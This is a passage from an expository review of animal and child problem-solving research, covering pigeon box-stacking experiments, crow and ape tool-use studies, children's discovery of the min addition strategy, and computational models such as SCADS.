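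Epstein tested the equations on people. Thirty students had to tie together two hanging strings that were too far apart to hold at once. The solution was to tie an object to one string and swing it like a pendulum. All 15 students who received a short, heavy object succeeded, in 2.75 minutes on average. Of the 15 who received the same object with a long rod and hook attached, 11 succeeded within the 15 minutes allowed, and several of the group's early attempts involved reaching with the rod. The group averaged 7.25 minutes, counting each failure as 15 minutes.

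With constants chosen for the short object, the equations produced a sequence of rising and falling behaviours much like the students'. But Epstein took the starting probabilities from data and estimated the other constants. The match therefore shows that the equations can describe such a performance, but it is weaker evidence that they could predict a new one. He gave only a verbal account of the pigeons' behaviour.

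### Birds that had the behaviours and still failed

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, repeated the original experiment with two birds, using a black dot as the target for pushing. After training, the first bird could push the box onto the dot in less than 40 seconds wherever the dot was, and it could climb onto the box and peck the banana. In the test, it pushed the box around almost the entire arena for 20 minutes, even though the box was often close to the banana.

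Cook and Fowler reread the 1984 paper and saw that they had left out a step, extinguishing pushing when the target dot was absent. Their bird had also received grain as soon as the box touched the dot, so it may have learned simply to push until food arrived. They added unrewarded periods without the dot and delayed the food until two seconds after the box reached the dot. Six sessions later, the bird pushed only when the dot was there and stopped when the box reached it. It then solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push moved the box closer to the banana. The second bird, which had the improved training before its first test, took 166 seconds.

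The researchers made two changes at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The first bird had also seen the problem before, but the second bird succeeded on its first test, which suggests that earlier exposure wasn't necessary.

On the component tests alone, the first bird's failure looked like a late connection, because the bird could do both things but did not combine them. But Cook and Fowler fixed it by retraining one component, without any practice in combining the two. Their test of pushing had always included the dot, so it could not reveal that the bird would push just as eagerly without one. A bird has a component only if it performs the behaviour when the situation calls for it and stops when the situation changes. The product rule leaves this out. In the formula p^k, a stronger component can only help, but this bird failed because one of its behaviours was so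 strong that it crowded out the other.

One of Luciano's birds had a similar problem with climbing. It had learned to stand on the box with its head bowed, so when it climbed up under the banana, it couldn't see it and didn't peck. Luciano retrained it to stand upright, but it still did not complete the sequence in the final test, and neither did another bird that had all the necessary behaviours. Only one of Luciano's birds fully succeeded. It solved the problem on its first trial but became less consistent on the next two, when there was still no food. Luciano had never extinguished jumping in this bird, and it never jumped, so extinguishing jumping isn't always necessary.

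The balance of training may matter too. In *Treino desigual dos comportamentos pré-requisito prejudica a interconexão de comportamentos em pombos*, Neves Filho, Knaus and Garcia-Mijares (2025) gave four pigeons unequal practice in the two behaviours, with a metal ring in place of the banana. Two birds had about twice as many sessions of pushing as of climbing and pecking, and had to reach a higher standard in pushing. The other two had the opposite training.

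None of the four solved the problem in its first 20-minute test. One bird with extra climbing practice solved it in the third test, after 13 minutes and 55 seconds. It spent most of that time on unrelated behaviour, but once it began to push towards the ring, it completed the sequence almost without pausing. The other three never succeeded. One of them had 39 pushing sessions, more than any other bird, but in the tests it only climbed on and off the box.

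These failures have several possible causes. The study had no control group, although two birds with balanced training had earlier solved the problem at the first attempt in the same apparatus. Neves Filho and colleagues also varied the amount of practice and the standard required together, so they could not separate their effects. All four birds learned to push first and climb afterwards, whereas Epstein and colleagues trained the two behaviours concurrently. The more recent behaviour may therefore have dominated regardless of the amount of practice. This would fit the results of the first test, in which all four birds climbed.

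Neves Filho and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which four pigeons learned to push for food and to climb and peck for water. None solved the problem at first, but two did after being retrained with food for both behaviours. An animal working for one reward may be unable to use a behaviour it learned for another.

### A box that no pigeon could stand on

A bird that solves the one-box problem may or may not understand that the box helps because the bird can stand on it. Researchers use the term means–end understanding for knowing what makes an object a means to a goal. To test for it, Cook and Fowler built two blue boxes of the same size. One had a flat top. The other had a funnel sticking up from the middle and blunt metal points around the rim, which kept pigeons from standing on it.

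The birds learned to push both blue boxes to the dot about equally well. They practised standing and pecking only on boxes of other colours. In the test, both blue boxes stood at the same distance from the banana. A bird that understood what the box was for should have ignored the one with the funnel, while a bird that was only repeating rewarded behaviours had no reason to prefer one box over the other.

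The bird that had solved the one-box problem in 166 seconds failed both of its two-box tests, which lasted about ten minutes each. It went back and forth between the boxes. In the first test it moved the useless one 138 centimetres and the useful one 108.

The other bird, which was new to experiments, reached the banana in all three of its two-box tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds. But it pushed both boxes about, and in the second test it spent most of the first two minutes on the useless one. With only the flat box, it took 24 seconds, and 92 per cent of its pushes brought the box closer to the banana, compared with between 53 and 75 per cent for the same box in the two-box tests. The bird could tell the boxes apart. When it later earned food only for pushing the useless box to the dot, it learned to choose that box within one session.

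These results make it unlikely that the two birds solved the one-box problem by understanding what the box was for, since neither consistently showed that understanding when it was needed. They can't show that pigeons in general lack means–end understanding. A third bird also failed, but it hardly touched the boxes, and the researchers never checked whether it could solve the problem with one box. With two boxes present, the birds also steered the useful box badly, so the second box disrupted more than their choice. A bird with some understanding might still be distracted by two objects that had both brought it food. Cook and Fowler accept that the birds might have chosen better if they had practised standing on the flat blue box itself.

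Neves Filho and colleagues tried similar tests on their one successful bird. Given its training box and a much smaller box of the same colour, it climbed on both but pushed neither. Given the training box and a ping-pong ball, it ignored the ball and promptly solved the problem twice. They conclude that similar objects compete for control of the bird's behaviour, and that the two-box failures are not necessarily evidence about its grasp of cause and effect. But the bird had already received food for its first solution, so it may have been repeating a rewarded sequence.

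Ellen and Pate (1986) replied to Epstein in *Is Insight Merely Response Chaining?*, concluding that experiments could not settle the dispute between cognitive psychologists and behaviourists because it was one of attitude. The two-box test suggests that experiments can settle at least parts of it, because the two views predict different behaviour. Cook and Fowler propose another test, for the step that Epstein and colleagues left unexplained. Cook and Fowler suspect that a bird pushes the box towards the banana because it has often found food near the banana. If so, a bird that has been rewarded equally often at a second place, with no banana above it, should have trouble deciding where to push the box.

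## What apes, monkeys, rats and crows had learned before they solved a tool problem

Epstein and colleagues chose pigeons because they believed that even chimpanzees cannot solve the box problem without certain earlier experiences. If experience with the components is necessary, no animal should succeed without it. This is hard to test in wild-caught animals, which, like Sultan, may have learned a component before capture. A weaker claim is that animals with such experience succeed sooner or more often. The experience does not appear to be sufficient, because several pigeons had learned every behaviour and still failed.

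### Experience that speeds up success

Ebel and Call, in *The interplay of prior experience and motivation in great ape problem-solving*, describe a 1945 experiment in which Birch gave chimpanzees a hoe and put food out of their reach. Most failed to rake it in, but they succeeded after a period of free play with sticks. They got no food for playing, so they could learn what a stick does without being rewarded for raking. The result suggests that most of them needed this experience, although having a second try at the problem may also have helped.

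Ebel and Call separated the two influences by varying the order of play and testing. They gave 25 great apes at Leipzig Zoo a transparent box with a tube on top. A stone dropped down the tube knocks loose a platform inside, and any food on the platform slides out. One group explored the empty box for four sessions, then had four sessions with food in it. The other had the sessions in the reverse order.

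Nineteen of the 25 apes dropped a stone successfully at least once, and the order made no measurable difference to how often they succeeded. On the first trial with food, however, apes that had already explored the empty box solved the problem faster and spent less time trying to reach the food directly. Exploration therefore helped but was not necessary. Some of the apes' earlier tests had involved putting objects into tubes, so they may already have had the component experience that some would consider necessary. Ebel and Call mention unpublished tests in which some chimpanzees without this background also succeeded.

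Experience can also make a problem harder to solve. Ebel and Call cite an experiment in which chimpanzees had to spit water into a tube to make a peanut float within reach. Some chimpanzees did so only after the researchers installed a new water dispenser, perhaps because these animals knew the old one as a place to drink.

The variety of experience may matter as well as the amount, but in one study, parrots with varied practice and parrots with uniform practice had similar success rates on a new task. Ibáñez de Aldecoa, Auersperg and colleagues (2022), in *Ratcheting up tool innovation in Goffin's cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana)*, taught seven birds to use a metal hook in three tasks, which required pulling up, down and towards the bird. Six others had about the same number of trials, but only with the upward pull. Both groups then attempted the new task, which again required an upward pull.

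The groups differed on another task, in which the birds chose between two hooks already in place, only one of which would drag food along when pulled. All seven birds with varied experience learned to choose correctly, taking 5.6 sessions on average. The other group averaged nine sessions, and three of its six birds had not learned the task by the tenth and final session. The birds hardly had to handle the hooks, so better motor skill probably does not explain the difference. The experiment supports the claim that experience helps, but it does not show an ability appearing suddenly, because the birds learned over several sessions.

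### One behaviour or both, in one place or two

In *Insight in the white rat*, Neves Filho, Stella and colleagues (2015) taught two rats both to dig and to climb, two only to dig, and two only to climb. To reach food, each rat then had to dig through wood shavings, find a hidden tunnel and climb the stairs beyond it. The two rats with both skills each solved the problem in less than three minutes, and the other four failed. If the training had made no difference, there would have been a one in 15 chance that the two successful rats were the two taught both skills.

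The four unsuccessful rats then had brief training in the behaviour they lacked. On a second test only one of them solved the problem, and it did so gradually. Some experience of both behaviours was therefore not enough to ensure success. The training in the second behaviour may have been too short, or the rats' earlier failure may have discouraged them from digging or climbing in that apparatus.

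Where the animals learn each skill can matter too. *New Caledonian crows can interconnect behaviors learned in different contexts* (Neves Filho, Knaus and Taylor, 2019) describes two earlier experiments in which capuchin monkeys learned to join two pieces into a longer tool and, separately, to rake in food with a tool. In a test in their living quarters, the monkeys combined the two skills when they had learned both there, but not when they had learned joining in an experimental chamber and raking in their living quarters.

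In Epstein's terms, the chamber may have been one of the stimuli that prompted joining, so the monkeys lacked part of that repertoire in their living quarters. If so, testing a component skill in the chamber would have overestimated what they could do elsewhere.

All seven monkeys that learned both behaviours in their living quarters solved the problem, using pieces they had not seen in training. The solution was sudden only in monkeys that had practised the two behaviours unequally. Unequal practice seemed to keep the pigeons from finding a solution, so there is no simple rule about the best balance.

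### Crows with some of the parts

New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild, and they seem to depend less on where they were trained. Neves Filho and colleagues gave six of them a problem spread over two cages. A crow had to open a cloth door, fly into the next cage, take a stone from a box, carry it back and drop it on a collapsible platform. Over the previous five months, four of the crows had learned to drop stones, open the cloth door, choose between two boxes, and open the door to enter another cage, all in other experiments and for various rewards. The other two had learned all but the last of these skills.

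One of the four crows with full door experience solved the problem in its first ten-minute test, after 5 minutes and 27 seconds. The other five crows then had one session of finding scattered stones and bringing them to the platform. After that, the remaining three crows with full door experience solved the problem, one immediately and two in their second session, but the two without it never did. In this small sample, using the door to reach a new place seems to be a necessary component. Practice in fetching stones was not necessary, since one crow solved the problem without it, but it probably helped the others.

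These three crows succeeded after failing earlier, but only one of the four rats did. Neves Filho and colleagues suggest that crows may combine behaviours by a different mechanism or may have learned more in the wild. With so few animals, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the crows' favour about one time in nine.

The crows also did more than repeat a fixed sequence. Three of the four solved two rearranged versions of the problem, which required the same acts in a new order. But before their first solution, all four opened a box they could see was empty. They seem to have done this out of habit, because opening boxes had earned them food before.

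In 2010, Alex Taylor and three colleagues tested whether crows that had practised the steps of a tool problem also needed practice in linking them. A crow had to pull up a string to get a short stick, use that to draw a long stick out of a barred box, and use the long stick to get meat out of a hole. Three crows that had practised both the steps and the links solved the problem with few errors. Four others could pull up strings and get meat with a long stick, but they had never used one tool to get another or pulled up a string with a tool on it. Two of them did as well as the fully trained crows, and the other two succeeded after repeated attempts.

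Two crows succeeded at the first attempt after learning only the separate steps, so practice at linking the steps was not necessary. This is unsurprising on a chaining account, in which each act leads to the next without a plan. The long stick had brought the crows food, so it may have become attractive in itself, and a crow that uses a stick to get food might also use one to get another attractive object.

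In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009), Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues put food in one tube and sticks in four others, all too deep for a crow to reach with its beak, and left a short stick on the table. Depending on how deep the food and the longest stick were, a crow needed one, two or three tools in sequence. Three of the six crows had earlier pulled sticks out of the tubes with their beaks and used them to get food.

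| Crow | Had pulled sticks from tubes | Two-tool trials solved | Three-tool trials solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betty | Yes | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Pierre | Yes | 3 of 6, plus 2 with a tool he fetched himself | 0 of 3, plus 2 with a twig he fetched himself |
| Uék | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Nalik, Barry and Kenny | No | 0 of 8 each | 0 of 4 each |

The earlier practice clearly helped, but it was not necessary, because Barry began to use tools in sequence after more trials and solved 7 of 18 further two-tool problems. Extra trials were not always enough, since Kenny had 77 and never used one stick to get another.

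Uék's behaviour supports the idea that the sticks had become attractive in themselves. Even on trials without food, she used the short stick to pull out others and then poked them into the empty food tube. But a second experiment makes it less likely that crows need to practise pulling out sticks. During training, the tool container held food and stones but never tools. Corbeau, a crow new to the task, still pulled out a stick on his first trial that required one. He solved 30 per cent of his first ten three-tool trials and 69 per cent of the next 13. The practice in the first experiment may therefore have helped mainly by teaching the birds that the tubes were worth attention.

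### Knowing what a platform does

Knowledge of an effect can also be a useful component. *The role of experience in problem solving and innovative tool use* (2009) reports an experiment with crows that used the same kind of collapsible platform the apes later faced. The crows did not already tend to drop stones into holes. Some learned to drop stones on the platform. Others learned, without any stones, only that the platform collapses, and they too went on to drop stones down the tube and get the food.

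This is hard to explain if every component must be a trained action. The crows may have learned that the platform needs a push and realised that a falling stone would provide one. Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation in *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?* with twelve wild-caught crows. Each crow first pushed the platform down with its beak 30 times. The researchers then put the tube in place and laid out ten blocks. Five weighed 15 grams, enough to work the platform, and five weighed 1 gram, which was too little.

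Only two of the twelve crows dropped any blocks. One dropped a single light block and gave up. The other got the food in ten trials, but dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones. The researchers then taught the other eleven crows, including the one that had given up, to drop stones. When these birds next had a choice of blocks, they picked a heavy one first on 125 of 140 trials. Crows can therefore tell the blocks apart and learn that weight matters, but the two that invented block dropping did not use weight to choose their blocks.

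Knowing that the platform collapses can replace practice in dropping stones, but it was not enough for ten of the twelve crows. This knowledge did not have to include an understanding of force. Neilands and colleagues suggest that the birds may have learned that contact with the platform brings food, or that they may have poked a block into the tube to extend their reach and let go when it proved too short.

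The second possibility would fit a chaining account, because these crows already poke with objects. A difference between the two experiments also fits that account. In the earlier experiment, the crows had to reach through a short tube with their beaks to push the platform, which may have taught them to put things into the tube. Neilands and colleagues removed the tube during this training, and a smaller share of their birds dropped anything. Two of the three crows that invented stone dropping in the earlier experiment had also grown up in captivity, which may have made them less wary.

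### Pulling up a string

Some sudden solutions seem to need no practice with component skills. A crow on a perch can reach meat hanging from a string by pulling the string up with its beak, stepping on the slack to hold it, and repeating. Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, gave this problem to four wild-caught crows. Three got the meat on their first trial and the fourth on its second, within 6 to 37 seconds of first touching the string.

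A crow might get the meat by working out the solution in advance, but Taylor and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, a feedback loop between movement and sight. Each time the crow pulls and then steps, the meat comes visibly closer and stays there. If seeing this is rewarding, the crow repeats the action, so one lucky pull and step can start a smooth sequence.

To test this, the researchers hung the string through a hole three centimetres wide in a wooden board. A crow could now see the meat only from directly above, where it is hard to judge whether something is coming closer. A crow that had worked out the solution in advance should have had little trouble. The four experienced crows got the meat on only two to nine of their ten trials. They followed 56 per cent of their pulls with a step, down from 96 per cent, and made ten times as many errors. They went wrong in 63 per cent of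 their attempts when they had not looked down the hole first, and in 9 per cent when they had.

Of four crows with no experience of string pulling, one solved the restricted problem, and it improved gradually. Another pulled the string 188 times but never stepped on it. Four other inexperienced crows had a mirror that showed the meat from the side. Two of them solved the problem, making about as few errors as the experienced crows.

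The experienced crows are the most informative because they could both pull and step, and had combined the two many times, yet the combination partly broke down when they could no longer see its effect clearly. In ordinary string pulling, crows therefore seem to link pulling and stepping largely by seeing the effect of each movement. The evidence from the beginners is weaker, since each group had only four birds, and one of the successful crows had its back to the mirror in two of its six successes. But Neilands and colleagues cite a later experiment in which the strings lay in loops, so that the first pulls did not move the food, and the crows' performance again dropped sharply.

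Feedback alone can't explain why species differ so much. Goldfinches and siskins can learn from rewards and hold food with their feet, but only 6 per cent of goldfinches and 35 per cent of siskins solved the ordinary string problem within an hour. Taylor and colleagues suggest that crows and parrots, which have larger associative areas in the brain, may connect a movement with its effect more quickly.

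### Tools and food out of sight

The feedback account and Epstein's automatic chaining both rely on what the animal can see as it acts. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) therefore kept crows from seeing more than one stage of a problem at a time. (A metatool is a tool used to get another tool.) They built a wooden screen with a compartment on each of its four sides, so a crow could see into only one large compartment at a time.

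In the stick version, one large compartment held food on a platform that the crow needed a stone to collapse. Another held a stone in a tube, and the third held a stick in a tube as a distraction. The crow inspected all three, then found a short stick in the small compartment. It had to take this stick to the tube with the stone, use it to pull the stone out and carry the stone to the platform. The researchers stopped the trial if the crow went to the wrong place. They varied the positions of the two tubes, so the crow had to remember where the stone was. The stone version reversed the roles of the tools.

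Fourteen crows took part, and each had to get 16 of 20 trials right to pass. Eleven eventually passed the stick version, four of them with no more than five errors, and one made no errors in 20 trials. Only four of the fourteen passed the stone version. Gruber and colleagues suggest that stones may be harder for the crows to handle or keep in mind, since the crows use sticks but not stones in the wild.

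All the crows had already practised taking the right tool to an apparatus on another side of the screen, and they made an average of nearly 39 errors over two stages of this training. A defender of chaining could argue that a remembered cue can prompt the next step just as a visible one does. On this account, the crow has learned that a platform with food requires a stone, remembers where it saw one, and uses its stick there as it would to get food. Each step leads to the next without the crow ever having imagined the whole sequence.

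Another experiment weakens this explanation. Gruber and colleagues mixed the two versions with shortcut trials, in which the crow found a stone at the start and could take it straight to the food. In the stone version it also started with a stone, but had to use it to get a stick. The right first move depended on which apparatus held the food, and the crow couldn't see the food when it chose. Four of eight crows reached the criterion, after 25 to 69 trials. The crow that had made no errors in the stick version was one of the four that failed.

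Gruber and colleagues conclude that some crows plan several moves ahead, and the review *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* accepts their evidence as conclusive. The results rule out chaining that depends only on what the crow can see. They are weaker evidence of planning, because a crow could use its memory of the food to choose its first move and then choose the second only once it had the new tool. Either way, practice with the components was not enough, since all the crows had completed the training and many still failed.

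### Short pieces joined into a long tool

*Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (von Bayern, Danel and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which eight wild-caught crows had to build a tool, rather than find one ready-made as in the metatool experiments. The crows first learned to use sticks 15 centimetres long to push food along a track and out of a box. The researchers then replaced the sticks with pieces 8 centimetres long, some hollow and some thin enough to fit inside the hollow ones. Each piece was too short to reach the food, and nobody had trained the crows to join them.

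Four of the eight crows joined two pieces and got the food, after handling the pieces for four to five and a half minutes. One succeeded on its first attempt to join them, and the others after three, seven and ten failed attempts. All four also joined pieces made of other materials. Köhler's chimpanzee Sultan had once joined two bamboo rods, but he had handled them for more than an hour, and someone had poked a finger into the opening to show it to him.

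The crows might have made their first long tool by accidentally combining two skills they already had, poking sticks into holes and using long sticks. Crows inherit a tendency to poke, and the hollow pieces contained modelling clay that held the parts together. A crow that poked a thin piece into a hollow one could have found itself holding a long stick, and the food it got with that stick would then have rewarded it for joining pieces.

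Von Bayern and colleagues doubt that the crows joined the pieces by accident, because of how the birds moved. Crows searching for food in a hole probe rapidly up and down, but these birds pushed the pieces together slowly and forcefully, then took the result straight to the box. This is reasonable evidence, though two of the birds had some opportunity to learn by trial and error during their seven and ten failed attempts.

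A further test varied the distance to the food. The crows began with a joined tool on 79 per cent of trials when one piece was too short to reach the food, and on 29 per cent when one piece was long enough. This difference suggests that they did not join pieces merely out of habit, though it was statistically significant in only two of the four birds. The crows had also just practised with ready-made long and short sticks at both distances, so they could have learned to use a long tool when the food was far away.

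Finally, the researchers gave three of the crows pieces so short that a usable tool took at least three of them. A crow called Mango tried to add a third piece on his first trial, made a usable three-piece tool on his fourth, and later built tools from four pieces. The other two had also earned food many times by joining two pieces, but they kept making two-piece tools that were too short and never tried to add a third piece.

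## How children discover new strategies, trial by trial

The crows that joined two pieces into a longer tool did so within minutes, so an observer could watch the whole change. Children's arithmetic changes over months, and most tests measure only the beginning and end. A child who fails in spring and passes in autumn may have improved a little every week or all at once in July. Comparing age groups doesn't show which happened, because the average can rise smoothly even if every child improves suddenly, as long as they do so at different ages.

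Psychologists use microgenetic studies to examine how children discover new strategies. *The microgenetic method* (1991) lists three requirements: researchers observe individual children throughout the period of change, make observations frequently relative to how fast the change happens, and analyse every trial to infer what produced the change. On each trial they record the child's answer and strategy, or method of reaching it. They can then line up the children's records on the trial where each child first used a new strategy, and compare the trials just before and after it.

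Flynn, Pine and Lewis, in *The Microgenetic Method*, describe a case where testing the same children repeatedly changed the conclusion. Comparisons of age groups had suggested that children gradually learn to sort things into categories to remember them. Schlagmüller and Schneider (2002) instead tested 8- to 12-year-olds nine times over 11 weeks, using sets of 20 picture cards. The children went rapidly from random arrangements to nearly perfect sorting.

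### From counting everything to counting on

The best-known discovery in this literature is the min strategy for addition. To add 2 and 9, a child says "nine" and counts on "ten, eleven". It is called "min" because the child counts on by the smaller number, the minimum. Schools usually teach the sum strategy, in which the child counts out two objects or fingers, counts out nine more, and then counts them all from one.

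| Strategy for 2 + 9 | Numbers the child counts through | Counting steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1–2, then 1–9, then 1–11 | 22 |
| Shortcut sum | 1–11 | 11 |
| Counting on from the first number | 3–11 | 9 |
| Min | 10–11 | 2 |

Siegler and Jenkins watched children make this discovery in a 1989 study, which *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) describes in detail. They saw eight children, aged 4 and 5, every week for 11 weeks and read them about 15 problems each time. After each problem, they asked how the child had got the answer, said whether it was right, and gave a gold star if it was. They also classified the child's behaviour from videotape. As far as they could tell, the children's schooling covered only the sum strategy, yet seven of the eight began to use the min strategy during the recorded sessions.

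The children already had most of the skills the new strategy requires. Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014) point out in *Two Plus Three Is Five* that the sum strategy itself consists of older skills. A child who can hand over a requested number of objects does this once for each number in the problem, then answers the familiar question of how many there are altogether.

Jones and VanLehn split the step from the sum strategy to the min strategy into three independent changes: the child counts the second number and the running total at the same time, puts the larger number first, and says the first number instead of counting up to it. All eight children found the shortcut sum strategy, which makes the first change. Some then began putting the larger number first, which left only the last change. That change would be a late component if these children could not yet start counting from the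 middle of the number list, and a late connection if they could but had never done so when adding.

The children's method of adding changed abruptly, but they could already add, so this was not a sudden onset in the sense used here. Most of their answers were right both before and after the change, so their accuracy would hardly have shown it.

### Slow trials without an impasse

Many theories of learning hold that people discover a new method when they reach an impasse, when nothing they know will achieve their goal. The idea is also prominent in research on human insight problems. Siegler and Jenkins looked for impasses and found none. Although the children took longer than usual on the trial where they first used the min strategy and on the trials just before it, error rates gave no sign that these problems were especially hard, and some children had earlier solved the same problem on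 which they made the discovery.

From the eighth week, the researchers added challenge problems such as 2 + 23, which takes 50 counting steps with the sum strategy and two with the min strategy. Jones and VanLehn write that no child first used the min strategy on such a problem, although the list of discovery problems they quote includes 1 + 24. Percentages in Grupe and Bray's *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems* (1997) imply that five of the seven discoveries came on small problems, one on a larger problem and one on a challenge problem. Small problems made up about two thirds of the total after the preliminary sessions, according to Giles, Perfors and Mollica in *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*. The discoveries were therefore distributed across problem types roughly as expected by chance.

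In Grupe and Bray's own study, hard problems played a larger part in discovery. They tested 27 kindergartners twice a week for 12 weeks, without teaching them any strategy. Children first used the min strategy equally often on small, larger and challenge problems, although each session had twice as many small problems as either of the other kinds. They were thus about twice as likely to discover the strategy on any given harder problem as on a small one. Failure still wasn't necessary for discovery, since the children discovered other strategies mostly on small problems and usually got the answer right when they first used a new one.

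### First use and general adoption

After children first used the min strategy, their use of it grew slowly. They kept mixing it with older strategies and answers from memory, sometimes switching from one trial to the next. Köhler's young chimpanzee Koko also took much longer to succeed reliably than to succeed once, but Koko failed in between, whereas these children had other methods that worked.

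After the challenge problems, children who had already found the min strategy used it far more often, even on ordinary problems, but those who had not found it did not start using it. A researcher who looked only at how often children used the strategy would see a steep rise in the eighth week and might date the discovery to then, although most of these children had discovered it earlier.

Children who were more aware of their discovery adopted the new method faster. Some could explain it on the first trial where they used it, and one called it a "smart answer". Others denied using it even though the videotape showed they had. The more aware group later used it on about 60 per cent of the trials where they counted, and the less aware group on under 10 per cent. Being able to describe a method may make it easier to choose again. The comparison covers only seven children, though, and the more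 aware ones may simply have been better at arithmetic.

### A shortcut that children used before they reported it

Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, chose a type of problem that let them detect a new strategy without relying on what the child said. A child who sees that the answer to 18 + 5 − 5 is the first number can answer almost at once, much faster than one who adds and subtracts.

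Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, reports that researchers tested 39 German second graders and kept the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session. The study had eight weekly sessions. The researchers credited a child with the shortcut if the child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating, and said that no calculation had been necessary. If the child answered just as fast but claimed to have added and subtracted, they called it an unconscious shortcut.

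Almost 90 per cent of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they used it consciously. They took an average of 12 seconds on the three trials before its first unconscious use, and less than three seconds on the first use itself. The time on first use had to be below four seconds because of how the researchers defined the shortcut. The 12-second average is more informative, because a gradual speeding-up would have lowered the times before the shortcut appeared. Four in five children reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it unconsciously.

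The gap was shorter for children who practised only problems of this type in four of the sessions. These children also found the shortcut earlier than children whose practice included problems such as 18 + 5 − 7, and used it more often, sometimes on problems where it gave the wrong answer. In the three trials before each child first used the shortcut consciously, they used it unconsciously 80 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent of trials in the experiment as a whole.

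Once these children had reported the shortcut, they used it for the rest of the session. In the next session, a week later, the share using it was below 35 per cent on each of the first four trials but above 90 per cent by the end. The first session alone would have suggested a sudden and complete change.

There is strong evidence that children began to act differently before they reported it, but calling the change "unconscious" is an interpretation. Solution times show that a child who answered in three seconds and said "I added and subtracted" gave an inaccurate report, but they don't show why. The child may have said it out of habit, or because arithmetic lessons require adding and subtracting.

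### What repeated testing adds and what reports leave out

Repeated testing also gives children practice, so the method can cause some of the change it records. Siegler and Stern's two groups show how much the choice of practice problems can matter. Flynn and colleagues recommend control groups for this reason, and add that long studies are expensive and can bore children until they drop out. A study that gives children gold stars for doing addition problems over eleven weeks can show how they can discover the min strategy, but not how soon they would have discovered it without that practice.

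Researchers can rely less on self-report by observing gestures as well as speech. Flynn and colleagues describe a study in which children explained how objects balance. About a third of the children talked about one feature of the problem while gesturing about another. These children were more likely to improve afterwards, even in the group that received the less effective teaching. Their gestures may have revealed a component they could not yet put into words.

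Researchers have to rely on behaviour when they study toddlers. In a study by Chen and Siegler (2000), children aged about one and a half or two and a half had to get an out-of-reach toy. Macmillan's *Toddlers' problem solving* explains that the right tool needed both a long enough shaft and a head at a suitable angle. The older toddlers more often used a tool instead of just reaching, and more often chose the right one. UC Davis' *Toddlers Impressive Learners, Study Shows* describes gradual improvement as the children repeated the task. Chen advises adults to explain an action while demonstrating it, so the study is better evidence of how toddlers learn to choose a tool than of unaided discovery.

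### A program that edits its own strategy

Shrager and Siegler (1998), in *SCADS*, built a computer simulation that starts with the sum strategy and arrives at the min strategy by changing its own steps. It represents a strategy as a list of operations, such as choosing a number, counting it out and counting everything. Siegler describes how the program gets from one strategy to the next:

- Practice makes the current strategy more automatic, which frees some of the program's limited attention.
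- The program spends the freed attention on two rules for change, which it applies to a record of the last problem it solved. One rule deletes repeated work. The other fixes the order of the steps if a strategy does better in a particular order.
- A check called the goal sketch tests each proposed strategy. Both numbers must be represented, and both must be part of the total. The program discards any proposal that fails, such as counting the first number twice, without trying it.
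- A strategy that passes joins the existing ones. The program chooses among them according to their past speed and accuracy.

A child using the sum strategy on 2 + 9 counts each object twice, once when setting it out and again in the final count. Dropping the repeated count gives the shortcut sum strategy. If the child also always starts with the larger number and skips the count up to it, the result is the min strategy.

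SCADS lets anyone inspect how completion happens. The operations are available from the start, practice gradually frees attention, and a new arrangement of the operations then appears in a single step. Epstein's automatic chaining requires the surroundings to prompt each act in turn, whereas SCADS can revise a procedure between problems. It also discovers strategies in the same sequence as children, without failing first, and challenging problems lead it to use the new strategies more widely.

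However, SCADS has to start with the sum strategy already divided into operations, a way of learning answers by association, the two rules for change and the goal sketch. Its designers included the goal sketch because Siegler and Jenkins had seen children invent several correct strategies but no incorrect ones. Hansen and colleagues object that nobody has explained how children could know what makes an addition strategy valid before they have mastered addition. They also note that SCADS moves between strategies far faster than children do, so it models the first use of a new strategy better than its slow spread.

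Direct evidence for the goal sketch is mixed. Siegler cites an experiment in which five-year-olds could judge strategies they had not yet used. *The application and development of an addition goal sketch* (2006) reports interviews with 20 kindergartners about correct and incorrect procedures. Under the theory, children who have a goal sketch should recognise counting on as correct, but the results did not support this prediction.

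In 2005, Siegler and Araya extended SCADS to Siegler and Stern's problems. They gave the program ordinary addition and subtraction and the knowledge that any number minus itself is zero. At first, the program calculated from left to right. With practice, it had enough spare attention to interrupt the calculation, initially near the end and then progressively earlier, until it compared the last two numbers before doing anything else. The program needed only two strategies to produce what had looked like five in the children, because one could interrupt the other at different moments.

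The program can report a strategy only when the number of uses multiplied by the average time per use passes a threshold. If the threshold were 10, a 12-second calculation would pass it on first use, while a three-second shortcut would need four uses. The delay before the program reports the shortcut therefore results from a rule its designers chose. The program found the shortcut in all 50 runs, and in 81 per cent of them it also used the shortcut unconsciously. Siegler concludes that the discovery is sudden in behaviour but is produced by gradual shifts in activation and attention.

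### Discovery without a goal sketch

Other programs reach the min strategy without testing whether a strategy is valid. Jones and VanLehn's program learns from experience when each of 16 operations will work. It sometimes tries an operation before a condition for it is met, and if the answer is still right, it drops that condition. It avoids bad strategies because someone tells it when a step will fail. The children got less feedback, since they learned only whether the final answer was right.

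Hansen and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a program that started with the sum strategy and a slight tendency to continue counting. The program discovered the shortcut sum by counting on past the first number instead of starting again at one. It moved towards the min strategy by remembering the result of counting out a number instead of counting it out again. Its error rate was 13.4 per cent, against 15 per cent for the children, and it never counted one number twice in place of the other. It needed no filter, because earlier learning kept the strategies it tried close to methods that worked. However, the program handled only sums up to 5, and on 13 per cent of trials it used a mixed strategy that nobody has reported in children.

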